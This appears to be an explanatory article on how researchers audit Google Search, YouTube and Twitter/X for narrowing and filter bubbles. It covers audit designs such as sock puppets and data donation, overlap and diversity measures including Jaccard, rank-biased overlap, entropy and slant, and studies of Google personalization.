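# Measuring Narrowing in Search and Recommendation Results: Audits of YouTube, Twitter/X and Google Search

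## What narrowing means and what an audit can see

Search engines and recommender systems (software that suggests the next video or post) pick a short list for each person from far more material than anyone could get through. Since about 2010, critics have argued that these lists isolate people by exposing them to fewer sources, subjects or opinions than they would otherwise see. Researchers test that claim with audits. They feed a system inputs they choose, or record what it shows real users, and infer how it behaves from the outputs, usually without seeing its code. They have audited Google Search, YouTube and Twitter (renamed X in 2023).

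In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the American activist Eli Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP". Both were educated, white, left-leaning women in the Northeast of the United States. One got investment information about the company and the other got news. One friend's first page had links about the spill, while the other's had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. Google returned about 180 million results for one and 139 million for the other. Pariser told the story in his 2011 book, *The Filter Bubble*. GOOD's *What the Ultra-Personalized Internet Is Hiding from You* is an edited excerpt from the book.

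"Filter bubble" is Pariser's name for the isolation that personalized selection causes. Pariser blamed it on a change Google made in December 2009, when it extended personalization to everyone. Personalization means differences in results that come from what a platform knows or infers about the user. Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results* explained that Google now kept a search history even for people who had not signed in. A boost for Amazon would do nothing in a search for a plumber, but it could move the site onto the first page for a query where it already ranked close. Pariser drew a much larger conclusion. "There is no standard Google result anymore," Pariser wrote in the book, warning that citizens would end up in "parallel but separate universes". In a radio interview of 17 May 2011, The Diane Rehm Show's *Eli Pariser* (2011), Pariser recalled a time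 when everybody who searched for Obama got the same results.

### How the three platforms fill a page

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, in which automated programs download pages from the web; indexing, in which Google analyses and stores those pages; and serving, in which the engine finds the pages that match a query and ranks them. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the factors in the ranking: the meaning of the query, how well a page covers the subject, signs of quality such as links from prominent sites, ease of use, and the searcher's location, past searches and settings. The weights depend on the query, so freshness counts for more in a search about the news than in one for a definition.

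Personalization then adjusts the order for some queries. It may move a single link, or put a block of videos above the web links for someone whose history suggests a preference for video. Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services* lists the account data that personalization can use, including age, gender, home address, activity on other Google services and data from outside services that the user has linked. Two people can also get different results without personalization. Google says time may be the biggest reason, because new pages appear by the minute and ranking changes reach its data centres at different times. Location, language and device also matter. Any of these might explain part of what Pariser's friends saw, and an auditor has to account for them before attributing a difference to the user's history.

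Google denies that its search engine puts people in filter bubbles and states that its systems are not designed to infer a person's race, religion or political affiliation. The dispute, however, is about outcomes. By Google's own account, the engine can recognise a page that someone has visited several times and move it to the top, so a habitual reader of one partisan site could get more of that site without any estimate of their politics. Google adds that a repeated query may also bring up new perspectives, which would have the opposite effect. It is impossible to tell from Google's description alone which effect is larger.

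Google now often places an AI Overview, a machine-written summary with its own links, above the search results. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, reproduces the company's account of how this works. The system passes snippets from the ranked search results to a language model, which may run further searches on related questions before writing an answer with links to supporting pages. The system chooses links by weighing relevance and quality against layout and "a diverse set of helpful sources". A narrow ranking would therefore carry over into the summary unless the related searches widened the pool of sources.

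According to YouTube, its homepage has no query to work from and relies mainly on the viewer's watch history, whereas the main signal for the "up next" list beside a playing video is that video. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026), an engineering paper on the live system, describes a retrieval model that fetches candidate videos and a ranking model that orders them. For "up next", the ranking model takes in short codes standing for the candidate video, the video now playing and the viewer's history. For the homepage, it takes in only the codes for the candidate and the history. A researcher using a new account, which has no watch history, can therefore learn something about "up next" but very little about the homepage.

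That paper judged its changes by "satisfied engagement" and treated gains of well under one per cent as substantial. YouTube gives its algorithm two goals, to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term satisfaction. Variety is not one of these goals, but pursuing them could still produce it, because viewers who tire of sameness are less satisfied. YouTube also says that recommendations should help people explore new topics.

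Twitter began with a chronological timeline, which showed posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. It later moved to a feed that ranks posts by how likely each user is to like them, reply to them or otherwise engage. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow. Researchers use the chronological timeline as a baseline for the ranked feed, though the baseline already reflects the user's choice of whom to follow.

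### Three claims inside one

Pariser's argument runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

- **Sameness within one person's results.** The items that a person gets are alike in source, topic or viewpoint. This likeness is homogeneity, and narrowing is a rise in it, over time or along a chain of recommendations.
- **Divergence between people.** Two people who ask for the same thing get lists that have less and less in common.
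- **Concentration across everyone.** Whoever asks, the results come from the same few sources.

How much results differ between people, how varied each person's results are, and how many sources are shown across all users are separate measures. Suppose two people each get ten links. If the twenty links come from twenty different newspapers, the lists differ as much as they can and neither is narrow. If both people get the same ten links from a single newspaper, the lists are identical and each has only one source. If both get the same ten links from ten newspapers, each list looks varied, but an eleventh newspaper gets no readers from that query, however many people type it.

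The BP searches compared two people on one occasion, so they can show divergence between people but not whether either friend's results had become more alike since the year before. The two women had similar politics, and their results differed in topic, finance for one and news for the other. The harm to democracy that Pariser feared also requires each person's results to lean toward one viewpoint, and that viewpoint to differ from person to person. Reducing one kind of narrowing can worsen another. Turning off personalization makes people's lists diverge less, but it also concentrates everyone's attention on the few sources at the top of the common list.

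Two related terms cause similar confusion. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether through their own choices or a platform's, so someone can be in one without being in a filter bubble. Some studies define a rabbit hole as a chain of recommendations that leads to increasingly similar videos, while others define it as one that leads to increasingly extreme videos. A chain of cooking videos could fit only the first definition.

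### Why researchers work from outside

American Airlines ran SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the display to favour the company's own flights and called the work "screen science". In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ruled that anyone who asked must be told the criteria for ordering flights and the weight of each. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) open *Auditing Algorithms* with this case and then explain why they doubt that requiring disclosure would work for internet platforms.

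Companies treat their ranking code as a trade secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because spammers would exploit a published formula. Even Reddit, which was open about most of its code, kept one part secret to guard against spammers. Publishing the code would also explain less than one might expect. A modern ranking system is built by many engineers, and its output depends on the personal data it processes, so the same code may treat two populations quite differently. Expert programmers who read the public part of Reddit's ranking code disagreed in public about what it did, and some of them ended up auditing it by feeding it data and observing the output.

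The systems also keep changing. Google runs hundreds of thousands of search experiments a year. In November 2026 it began a broad revision of its ranking, known as a core update, and within a couple of days announced that it was adding a new AI model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to Search. On 23 November, Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, invited users to connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. The next day Google gave notice of another core update that would, among other things, improve personalized results, according to *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update* (Schwartz, 2026). An audit that ran from October to December would have averaged results from several versions of Google Search, so every audit result needs a date.

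The main difficulty in measuring narrowing is that the systems respond to the people who use them. Researchers separate exposure, which is what a platform shows a user, from engagement, which is what the user clicks, watches or follows. Suppose a viewer's history contains fifty videos, all from one political side. The recommender may have offered only videos from that side, or it may have offered an even mix from which the viewer chose only that side. The viewer may also have ignored the recommendations and reached each video through a subscription, a search or a link from a friend. The history would look the same in all three cases because it records engagement and leaves out the videos the viewer passed over.

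With a record of everything on the screen, an auditor could tell these cases apart on any given day, but could not fully divide the responsibility between platform and viewer. Suppose the homepage shows five videos from each side on Monday and the viewer watches only those from their own side. YouTube builds the homepage mainly from watch history, so by Friday it might show eight videos from the viewer's side and two from the other. The platform's software has narrowed the viewer's exposure, but it did so in response to the viewer's clicks. Pariser ran into the same loop on Facebook, where links from conservative friends had vanished from his feed. He believed this happened because Facebook had registered that he clicked on progressive friends' links more often than on conservative friends' links.

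### Designs for an audit

Sandvig and colleagues based their audit designs on research on discrimination. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha, so a gap in replies suggested that employers were responding to the name. The method is strong because it changes one thing and holds the rest constant. Sandvig and colleagues adapt five designs for platforms. One is to read disclosed code. The other four study the platform from outside and differ mainly in who or what acts as the user.

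In a scraping audit, a program sends repeated requests to a platform and saves the results. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. An auditor of a search engine would send a fixed list of queries, perhaps every day for months, which suits questions about concentration and change over time. But a script with no user history reveals little about personalization. Sandvig and colleagues add that a researcher who collects outputs without varying anything will struggle to identify what caused a pattern in them.

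A sock puppet is an automated account or browser that imitates a user. A researcher can create two that differ only in what they watch, one left-leaning videos and the other right-leaning ones, and compare what YouTube then recommends to each. Because the researcher chose both histories, a difference beyond ordinary noise has a known cause. But puppets are less realistic than real users. A puppet that always clicks the top suggestion shows where the recommender would lead a viewer who did the same, and there may be few such viewers. Puppets also put false data into the system they are measuring. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, uses a separate term, "carrier puppet", for impersonated users whose activity affects the real system and may reach real people.

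Sandvig and colleagues expected legal risk to keep sock puppets out of many important studies. Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid automated access, and in 2014 breaking them was plausibly a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One member of the team had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly a crime. A federal court read the Act more narrowly in 2020, in a case Sandvig had helped bring, and sock puppets have become a standard tool.

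Sandvig and colleagues preferred to recruit people. In a crowdsourced audit, paid testers or volunteers carry out set tasks, such as running the same search from many countries and saving the page. The researcher still controls the task, and the searches come from real accounts. Sandvig and colleagues read the law as allowing a paid person to do what a program could not, though this seemed absurd to them.

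Researchers can also let people follow their normal habits and ask for the records. This method is the closest to real life but gives researchers the least control. Without random assignment, a finding that one group gets worse results could have many causes, and a sample with too few people of some kind will miss what happens to them. People's memories are also an unreliable source. In other survey research, self-reports of behaviour have been wrong as often as half the time where people felt pressure to give a particular answer. Researchers can avoid relying on memory by collecting data automatically, often through a browser extension that the user agrees to install, a method called data donation. An extension that saves the whole page, including suggestions that nobody clicked, captures exposure as well as engagement. It still cannot show what the same person would have seen after different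 clicks, or what a different recommender would have offered after the same clicks.

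## How the sameness of results is measured

Suppose two people open YouTube at the same moment and each get ten recommended videos. An auditor who saves both lists can ask how much they overlap, how many channels each includes, how similar the videos are in subject, and what their political leanings are. Researchers have separate measures for each question.

### Overlap between two lists

The simplest measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of items that both lists contain divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

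J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index (J) runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for lists with the same items. For lists of equal length, values in between are lower than the fraction of each list that is shared, which is 2J/(1 + J). If Ana and Ben each have ten videos and eight are on both lists, 80% of each list is shared, but the two lists together contain 12 different videos, so the index is 8/12, or 0.67. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) found a mean index of 0.58 between users who searched for the same election term on the same day, so an average pair had about six results out of eight in common.

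That study compared main domains, so two different articles on nytimes.com counted as a match. The choice of unit can reverse a result. If Ana and Ben each get five videos from Channel X and five from Channel Y, but have no video in common, the index is 0 for videos and 1 for channels.

The Jaccard index also depends on the lengths of the lists. If Ben scrolls down and sees 40 videos, including all ten of Ana's, the index is only 0.25. Containment, |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|), divides by the length of the shorter list and gives 1. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026), an audit of AI search tools by a company that monitors their citations, reported containment alongside Jaccard and calculated how much overlap chance would produce. Two lists of lengths m and n, drawn at random from a pool of U items, have mn/U items in common on average. If Ana and Ben each see ten videos, that is five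 shared videos when the pool holds 20, and 0.1 when it holds 1,000. An index of a third would therefore be no better than chance in the small pool but far above chance in the large one.

None of these measures depends on order, although people look mostly at the top of a list. Edit distance does take order into account, as the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring items that turns one list into the other. If Ben gets Ana's ten videos with the top two swapped, the Jaccard index is 1 and the edit distance is 1. But swapping the ninth and tenth videos also counts as one edit, and few viewers would notice that. Kendall's tau checks whether each pair of items stands in the same order in both lists. Like other standard rank correlations, it needs lists with the same items, as Corsi and Urbano (2024) point out in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*.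 Search results and recommendations seldom meet that condition.

*A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010) introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) to deal with both problems. The auditor takes the first d items of each list, finds the share A_d that they have in common, and repeats this at every depth. RBO is a weighted average of those shares:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A_d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

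The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. It can represent the chance that a reader goes on from one item to the next, so a reader looks at ten items on average when p = 0.9. Because real lists stop after a few items, researchers usually report an extrapolated value, which assumes that the agreement at the last visible item continues below it.

If the eight videos that the two lists have in common are in the same positions on both, the Jaccard index is 0.67 and the edit distance is 2, wherever the differing videos are. With p = 0.9, extrapolated RBO is 0.92 if the two differing videos are at the bottom and 0.56 if they are at the top. With p = 0.5, the scores are 1.00 and 0.11. Readers therefore need to know p to interpret an RBO score, and p should reflect how far down people look. The 2020 election study chose rank weights to match data on how often people click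 at each position.

RBO also requires a definite order, which lists with ties lack. If an auditor ranks channels by how often they appear on Ana's list, ten channels with one video each tie for first place. Corsi and Urbano showed that sorting tied items by an arbitrary label inflates the score, because the tied items then appear in the same order on both lists. One of their solutions is to average the score over every possible order of the tied items.

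Overlap measures treat any two different links as having nothing in common, even if the pages contain much the same text. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) used rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare the links that three search engines returned to automated browsers in four countries for queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict. They also compared the content and leaning of the results.

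### Spread within one list

Overlap reveals nothing about whether Ana's own list is varied. For that, many audits use Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a list is spread over its sources:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the share of the list that comes from source i, and H is measured in bits. If Ana's ten videos come from ten channels, H is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If they come from two channels with five videos each, H is 1 bit. The effective number, 2^H, is the number of equally represented sources that would have the same entropy, which is ten in the first case and two in the second. If one channel supplies five videos and five other channels supply one each, H is 2.16 bits and the effective number is 4.5, although six channels appear.

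Tannenbaum's "effective number" is a different quantity, the reciprocal of the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. For that six-channel list it is 3.3, because squaring gives the largest source more weight. Two audits that both report an effective number of sources may therefore not be comparable.

The highest possible entropy grows with the length of the list, from 3.32 bits for ten items to 5.32 for forty. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, calculated entropy over 40 recommendations at a time. They measured it along recommendation trails, the chains of videos reached by following one recommendation after another, and found that it fell from 4.59 bits at the first step to 3.12 at the tenth, or from about 24 effective channels to about nine. Because the lists differ in length, these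 entropies should not be compared with that of a ten-video homepage.

Chandio and colleagues use the variety of channels to approximate the variety of perspectives, because two channels that cover the same subject usually have different staff and audiences. This works less well when one company owns several channels, or when several channels repost the same clip. Entropy also does not depend on which channels appear, so if ten new channels replaced all ten of Ana's, H would still be 3.32 bits.

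The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, describes how unequally sources share the available places:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²m)

In this formula x_i is the number of items from source i, n is the number of sources and m is the mean number of items per source. G is 0 when all sources have equal shares and approaches 1 when a single source has nearly everything. It works badly on short lists. Ana's ten-channel list and the two-channel list both have a Gini of 0, because the channels within each list have equal shares. If four new channels with one video each replace two videos from each of the two channels, entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.37, but Gini also rises, from 0 to 0.27, which normally indicates greater concentration.

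The Gini coefficient also depends on whether the auditor counts sources that supplied nothing. If two of the ten channels in the pool supply Ana's whole list equally, Gini is 0.8 when all ten are counted and 0 when only those two are. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) examined hundreds of AI-written answers to Chinese queries. They counted only the sites that appeared and found a Gini of 0.90 for Baidu and 0.50 for Google. They also reported the top-source share, which is the number of items from the most frequent source divided by the total. This share depends only on the largest source, so it is 10% for Ana's ten-channel list but 50% for both the two-channel and six-channel lists.

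Some audits measure several properties of the results separately. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) compared the stories that Apple News editors and its algorithm picked over two months, measuring the diversity, concentration and evenness of sources. The editors' selections scored better on several of the measures.

### Four cases

Ana's and Ben's lists can each be varied (ten channels) or narrow (two channels with five videos each), and they can be identical or have nothing in common. That gives four cases:

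| Case | Jaccard index | Entropy of each list | Effective channels per list | Top-source share | Gini of each list | Entropy of both lists pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and shared | 1 | 3.32 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 3.32 |
| Varied and separate | 0 | 3.32 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 4.32 |
| Narrow and shared | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Narrow and separate | 0 | 1.00 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 2.00 |

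The Jaccard index distinguishes shared lists from separate ones, but it is the same for varied and narrow lists. Entropy, the effective number and the top-source share depend on how varied the lists are, but not on whether they are shared. The Gini coefficient is 0 in every case.

Pooled entropy, which treats Ana's and Ben's 20 videos as one list, takes a different value in each of the four cases, but only because the example is so tidy. Suppose both people get videos from the same four channels, with Ana getting three, two, three and two from them and Ben getting two, three, two and three. The pooled entropy is 2 bits, as in the narrow and separate case, even though the two lists now share all their channels and each has an entropy of 1.97 bits. No single number can distinguish the four cases in general, because they differ in two independent ways.

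Two numbers can. Pooled entropy is the average entropy of the separate lists plus a remainder, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two mixes of channels differ:

H(pooled) = ½ [H(Ana) + H(Ben)] + JS(Ana, Ben)

The remainder is 0 bits in the shared cases and 1 bit in the separate ones.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, make a similar split in a simulation that places each item on a numerical genre scale. Their inter-user diversity is the variance of the users' average positions, and their intra-user diversity is the average variance within each user's own consumption. They define the filter bubble effect as inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity. As with any single number, different situations can produce the same ratio. It equals 1 when both variances are 4, meaning users have varied consumption and differ a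 lot from each other, and also when both are 0.25, meaning users consume narrowly and hardly differ.

Earlier studies reported a trade-off in which personalized recommendations weakened filter bubbles but made users more alike. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, those studies measured filter bubbles roughly as 1/intra-user diversity and similarity between users as intra-user diversity/inter-user diversity. If each person's consumption becomes more varied and nothing else changes, the first measure falls and the second rises, so part of the trade-off may come from how the measures are defined. In their simulation, recommendations based on past consumption moved users toward the same popular items but barely changed how varied each user's consumption was.

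### Likeness of content

Ten channels may all be discussing the same football match. To detect this, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

An auditor can average this similarity over every pair of items on a list. Ana's ten videos make 45 pairs. Suppose two videos on the same subject have a similarity of 0.8 and two on different subjects have a similarity of 0.2. Ten videos about one match from ten channels would then have an average similarity of 0.8 and a channel entropy of 3.32 bits, while ten videos on ten subjects from one channel would have an average similarity of 0.2 and an entropy of 0. Intra-list diversity, a common measure in recommender systems research,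 is the average dissimilarity of the pairs, which can be calculated as one minus the average similarity.

Chandio and colleagues compared whole lists instead of pairs within a list. They joined the titles and descriptions of all the recommendations beside a video, then compared the embedding of that text with the embedding from the same position in another trail. For sock puppets with a history of mainstream videos, changing the seed video, where the auditor starts collecting recommendations, changed the subjects that came up but had no measurable effect on channel entropy.

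Li and colleagues found an even larger gap between the similarity of answers and the overlap of their sources. When Baidu and Google answered the same questions, the median similarity between answers was 0.70 to 0.81, depending on the engines and languages compared, while the sets of sites shown with those answers had Jaccard indices of 0.008 to 0.034. The researchers compared answers question by question but pooled the sites over all questions, so the results do not show that any particular pair of similar answers used different sources. Their embedding model cut off each text after 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so for longer answers they compared only the openings.

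Similarity scores have no natural unit, and comparing scores from different models is of little use. The scores are also poor at detecting differences of opinion. Speeches for and against gun control share much of their vocabulary, so an embedding may place them close together.

### Viewpoint

Measures of viewpoint start from slant, an estimate of how far left or right a source, video or post leans, usually on a scale from −1 to +1. The mean slant of a list shows which way it leans overall, and the variance, the average squared distance from that mean, shows how widely the slants are spread. An auditor needs both because very different lists can share a mean or a variance. If five of Ana's videos have a slant of −0.8 and five have +0.8, the mean is 0 and the variance is 0.64. Ten videos with a slant of 0 have the same mean but a variance of 0, and ten videos at +0.8 also have a variance of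 0 but a mean of 0.8.

A further measure relates what a platform recommends to what the user watched before. The auditor plots the slant of the recommended videos (r) against the slant of the watched videos (w) for many users and fits a straight line, whose slope is

b = Cov(w, r) / Var(w)

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) use a slope to measure how strongly recommendations follow a user's history. A slope of 1 means the recommendations are perfectly congenial, matching the user's own side. They found slopes of 0.58 for the first video on the homepage and 0.36 for the first eight. They explain that a slope of 0 is ambiguous because it could come from an even mix of left and right or from uniformly moderate videos. The slope would also be 0 if everyone got the same right-leaning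 list, so the mean and variance are needed as well to show what users actually got.

### Where slant scores come from

One method scores a source by who shares it. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2020) describes how Bakshy and colleagues scored 500 news domains based on how self-described liberals and conservatives on Facebook shared their stories. Scores run from −1, for domains shared almost only by liberals, to +1, for domains shared almost only by conservatives.

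Haroon and colleagues used Twitter in a similar way. For each YouTube video, they found the people who had tweeted about it and counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts those people followed:

Slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who tweeted a video follow 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing accounts between them, the video scores +0.5. The researchers scored a video only if the total number of these accounts exceeded 12. Near that minimum, a difference of one account on each side can change the video's category. Seven right-wing accounts and six left-wing ones give +0.08, which is in the centre category, while eight and five give +0.23, which is in the right-wing category.

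Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) developed a method for estimating the ideology of any political video on YouTube, including videos that nobody shares. CSMaP's *Academic Research* page lists the work under 2024. The researchers collected YouTube links from several hundred political forums on Reddit and placed the videos and forums on a common scale, assuming that videos popular in a forum match its politics. They then trained a language model to predict a video's score from its title, description, tags and channel name. On videos held back from training, the predictions correlated at 0.89 with the Reddit-based scores. They correlated at 0.66 with human coders' judgements, even after the researchers excluded videos on which the coders split between left and right.

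All three methods assume that people share, follow and upvote what they agree with. The scores therefore describe a video's audience more directly than its argument, so a conservative clip that liberals share to mock will score too far to the left. The classifier also scores any text, including the title of a cooking video, which matters because most viewing is not political. *Political content and news are polarized but other content is not*, which analysed about a million visits to YouTube videos by 1,874 American adults, describes non-political content as vastly more popular.

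### Labels for channels and labels for videos

Many audits give every video the slant of its channel, or every article the slant of its newspaper. This takes little effort because lists of labelled outlets already exist. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) argues that such labels, which researchers fix in advance and often reserve for outlets they consider misleading or highly partisan, reduce news to ready-made binary categories.

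Outlet labels hide differences within an outlet. Suppose a channel posts five interviews with left-wing politicians, scored −0.8 each, and five with right-wing politicians, scored +0.8 each. Its average is 0. If Ana gets only the left-wing interviews and Ben only the right-wing ones, their lists look identical and balanced under channel labels, but average −0.8 and +0.8 under video labels. *Reaching the bubble may not be enough* (2021) found this pattern among Twitter users in Brazil and Canada. Neutral news domains drew people from both sides, but those people tended to retweet the stories that suited them, and their politics matched the slant of the stories more closely than that of the domains. A study with outlet labels will probably underestimate how far apart users are, especially users of mainstream news.

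When auditors label single videos, each score rests on less data than a score for a whole channel. Averaging over a channel reduces the effect of an error in any one video's score.

### Narrowing in topic without narrowing in slant

On Monday Ana's homepage has ten videos on ten subjects, five with a slant of −0.8 and five with a slant of +0.8. By Friday all ten are about gun control, again five from each side and all from different channels. Entropy calculated over subjects instead of channels has fallen from 3.32 bits to 0. Mean slant is still 0, the variance of slant is still 0.64, and the entropy of channels is still 3.32 bits. A study of subjects would report severe narrowing, while a study of slant or channels would report none. If the ten subjects stayed but all the left-leaning videos disappeared, a study of slant could find narrowing where a study of subjects found none.

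The same audit can therefore find a rabbit hole on one measure and not on another. In research that CSMaP's *YouTube* page lists under 2026, following YouTube's recommendations led to "content rabbit holes", chains of videos similar to the one just watched. The researchers did not find that these chains led to ever more extreme politics, but CSMaP also reports that the recommendations moved users toward moderately conservative videos and an increasingly narrow range of ideology.

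### What to compare a list with

Suppose that eight of the ten videos on Ana's homepage lean right and two lean left. If 80% of all the available videos on the subject lean right, the recommender has only reproduced that mix. If the newest videos from the channels Ana subscribes to are evenly split, the recommender has narrowed the selection. If last month's homepage had nine videos from the right and one from the left, the selection has widened since then.

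Research on news recommenders builds these comparisons into its measures. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, or how unlike the items are, from normative diversity, or whether a list serves democratic aims. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) derived five normative measures from theories of democracy, and *D-RDW* (2025) applied versions of them to a news dataset. Representation compares the political parties in a list with those in the pool of available articles. Fragmentation compares the stories that different users receive, and calibration compares the list with what the user has already read. Someone who values relevance may see a close match with the user's history as a success, while a critic of filter bubbles sees it as the problem.

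Each benchmark has a weakness. Outside auditors rarely know everything that was available, so they may use the union of the results they collected, as Tannenbaum did for the chance baseline, but the platform has already filtered those results. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows and how often those accounts post. The user's own past is the easiest benchmark to obtain, but people's choices can narrow without a recommender. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) cites a study of film viewing in which users who did not follow recommendations also showed behaviour consistent with a filter bubble. Auditors using a before-and-after comparison would have attributed that behaviour to the recommender.

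Haroon and colleagues used the start of a recommendation trail as their benchmark. For videos of a given slant, exposure at depth d is

E_d = (% of videos with that slant at depth d) / (% with that slant at depth 0)

A ratio like this should appear with its starting percentage. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give an E of 2, but only the second would change what most of the list looks like.

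Any comparison between users also has to allow for the noise floor, the difference between the results that two identical users get at the same moment. Chandio and colleagues ran several puppets with the same set-up in parallel, measured how much their recommendations differed from one another, and subtracted that from the difference between puppets with different set-ups:

effect = difference across set-ups − difference within a set-up

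For Ana and Ben, the equivalent is to run the same homepage test on a second, identical Ana. If the two Anas share only eight videos, a Jaccard index of 0.67 between Ana and Ben is not evidence of personalization.

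## Fixed queries sent to Google from test accounts and volunteers' browsers

Pariser compared two friends' searches without knowing how much the results of two identical users would have differed. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues measured that baseline in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013). They sent Google the same queries from many accounts at the same moment, and included two identical accounts in each experiment. Their longer version (2017) added Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. The data date from the autumn of 2012 and the spring of 2013.

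### Setting the noise floor

Hannák and colleagues named five causes of difference that have nothing to do with who is searching, and dealt with each:

- New pages enter Google's index all the time, so the accounts sent each query at the same moment.
- Data centres can be out of step, so the researchers directed all their traffic to a single Google address.
- Google infers location from a computer's internet (IP) address. Unless location was under test, the accounts searched from neighbouring addresses.
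- One search can affect the next, which the researchers call carry-over. When they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, they got a page about the chain in Hawaii along with the Boston shop.
- Google tries out changes on some of its users, a practice known as A/B testing. Outsiders cannot switch these tests off, but they can measure their effect.

To find out how long one search carries over into the next, the researchers had one browser search for "test" and then "touring" while another searched only for "touring". When the gap was under ten minutes, the two lists for "touring" shared about seven links in ten, partly because the first browser got pages about the Turing test. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so the researchers left 11 minutes between queries.

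The twin account has the same settings as another account and does the same things at the same time. Any difference between their results is therefore noise, from A/B tests or anything else the other controls miss.

### How much real users' results differed

The researchers paid 200 Google users and 100 Bing users two dollars each to send their traffic through a server the team controlled. A web page then ran 80 searches in each person's browser. For every query, the server ran the same search in parallel from two newly created accounts. The team compared the user's results with a new account's, position by position, and then compared the two new accounts' results with each other.

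On Google, a user's results were on average 11.7% more likely to differ from a new account's than new accounts' results were to differ from each other. On Bing, the figure was 15.8%. Hannák and colleagues treat these figures as the shares of results that personalization changed.

The Google figure is a lower bound on personalization, because the users' searches had to use an unencrypted connection, on which Google turned off some kinds of personalization. But it overstates how much information users missed, because two neighbouring links that swap places count as two changed positions, although the user still has the same links.

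The most personalized Google queries included "gap", "hollister", "home depot", "greece" and "human rights". The researchers inspected the results and found that most of the personalization reflected location. For example, users saw links to different branches of a shop. Because all the searches reached Google from the same IP address, Google presumably knew the users' locations from their accounts. Google's results varied least for factual questions such as "what is gout". On Bing, the most personalized queries included "job creation", "tax cuts" and "abortion".

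### Which features of a user mattered

The researchers did not know the volunteers' histories, so they created accounts that differed in one feature at a time. To test gender, they set up a female account, a male account, one marked "other" and a second female account as a twin of the first. Each account ran 120 queries a day for 30 days. The queries came from Google's list of popular searches for 2011 and from WebMD, a health website.

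Only being logged in and the IP address had a measurable effect. Google gave logged-in users the same links as users without cookies, but about two of the links were in different positions. Searches from different American states had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing, so two lists of ten from different states shared more than nine links on average. DuckDuckGo's results were essentially identical wherever the search came from.

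The team found no effect from browser, operating system, age, gender, past searches, past clicks or websites visited. In an experiment close to the situation Pariser feared, they assigned each of ten accounts a news site, such as Fox News. Each account ran news searches 24 times a day for a month and always clicked on its site if it appeared in the top ten. Google did not move the favoured sites up, and the difference between these accounts' results and those of an account that never clicked did not grow over the month. Hannák and colleagues suggest that history may have affected results only briefly, through carry-over. They also caution that their method can detect personalization but cannot prove its absence, because they could test only some features and some queries.

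The same account's results varied about as much from one day to the next as results from two different states did on one day, with a Jaccard index of about 0.9 in both cases. Location errors can also mislead an auditor. Nine of 22 machines that the team rented from an Amazon data centre in Virginia got pages full of British links, apparently because Google had misidentified their location as the United Kingdom. If those machines had belonged to volunteers, their results would have looked heavily personalized.

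### Location as a possible route to a political bubble

Where people live is related to their income, race and politics, so a search engine could sort people politically knowing only their location. *Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) tested this by sending invented GPS coordinates to the mobile version of Google. Fifty machines around the United States that all reported the same coordinates got 94% identical results, which confirmed that Google relied much more on the coordinates than on the IP address.

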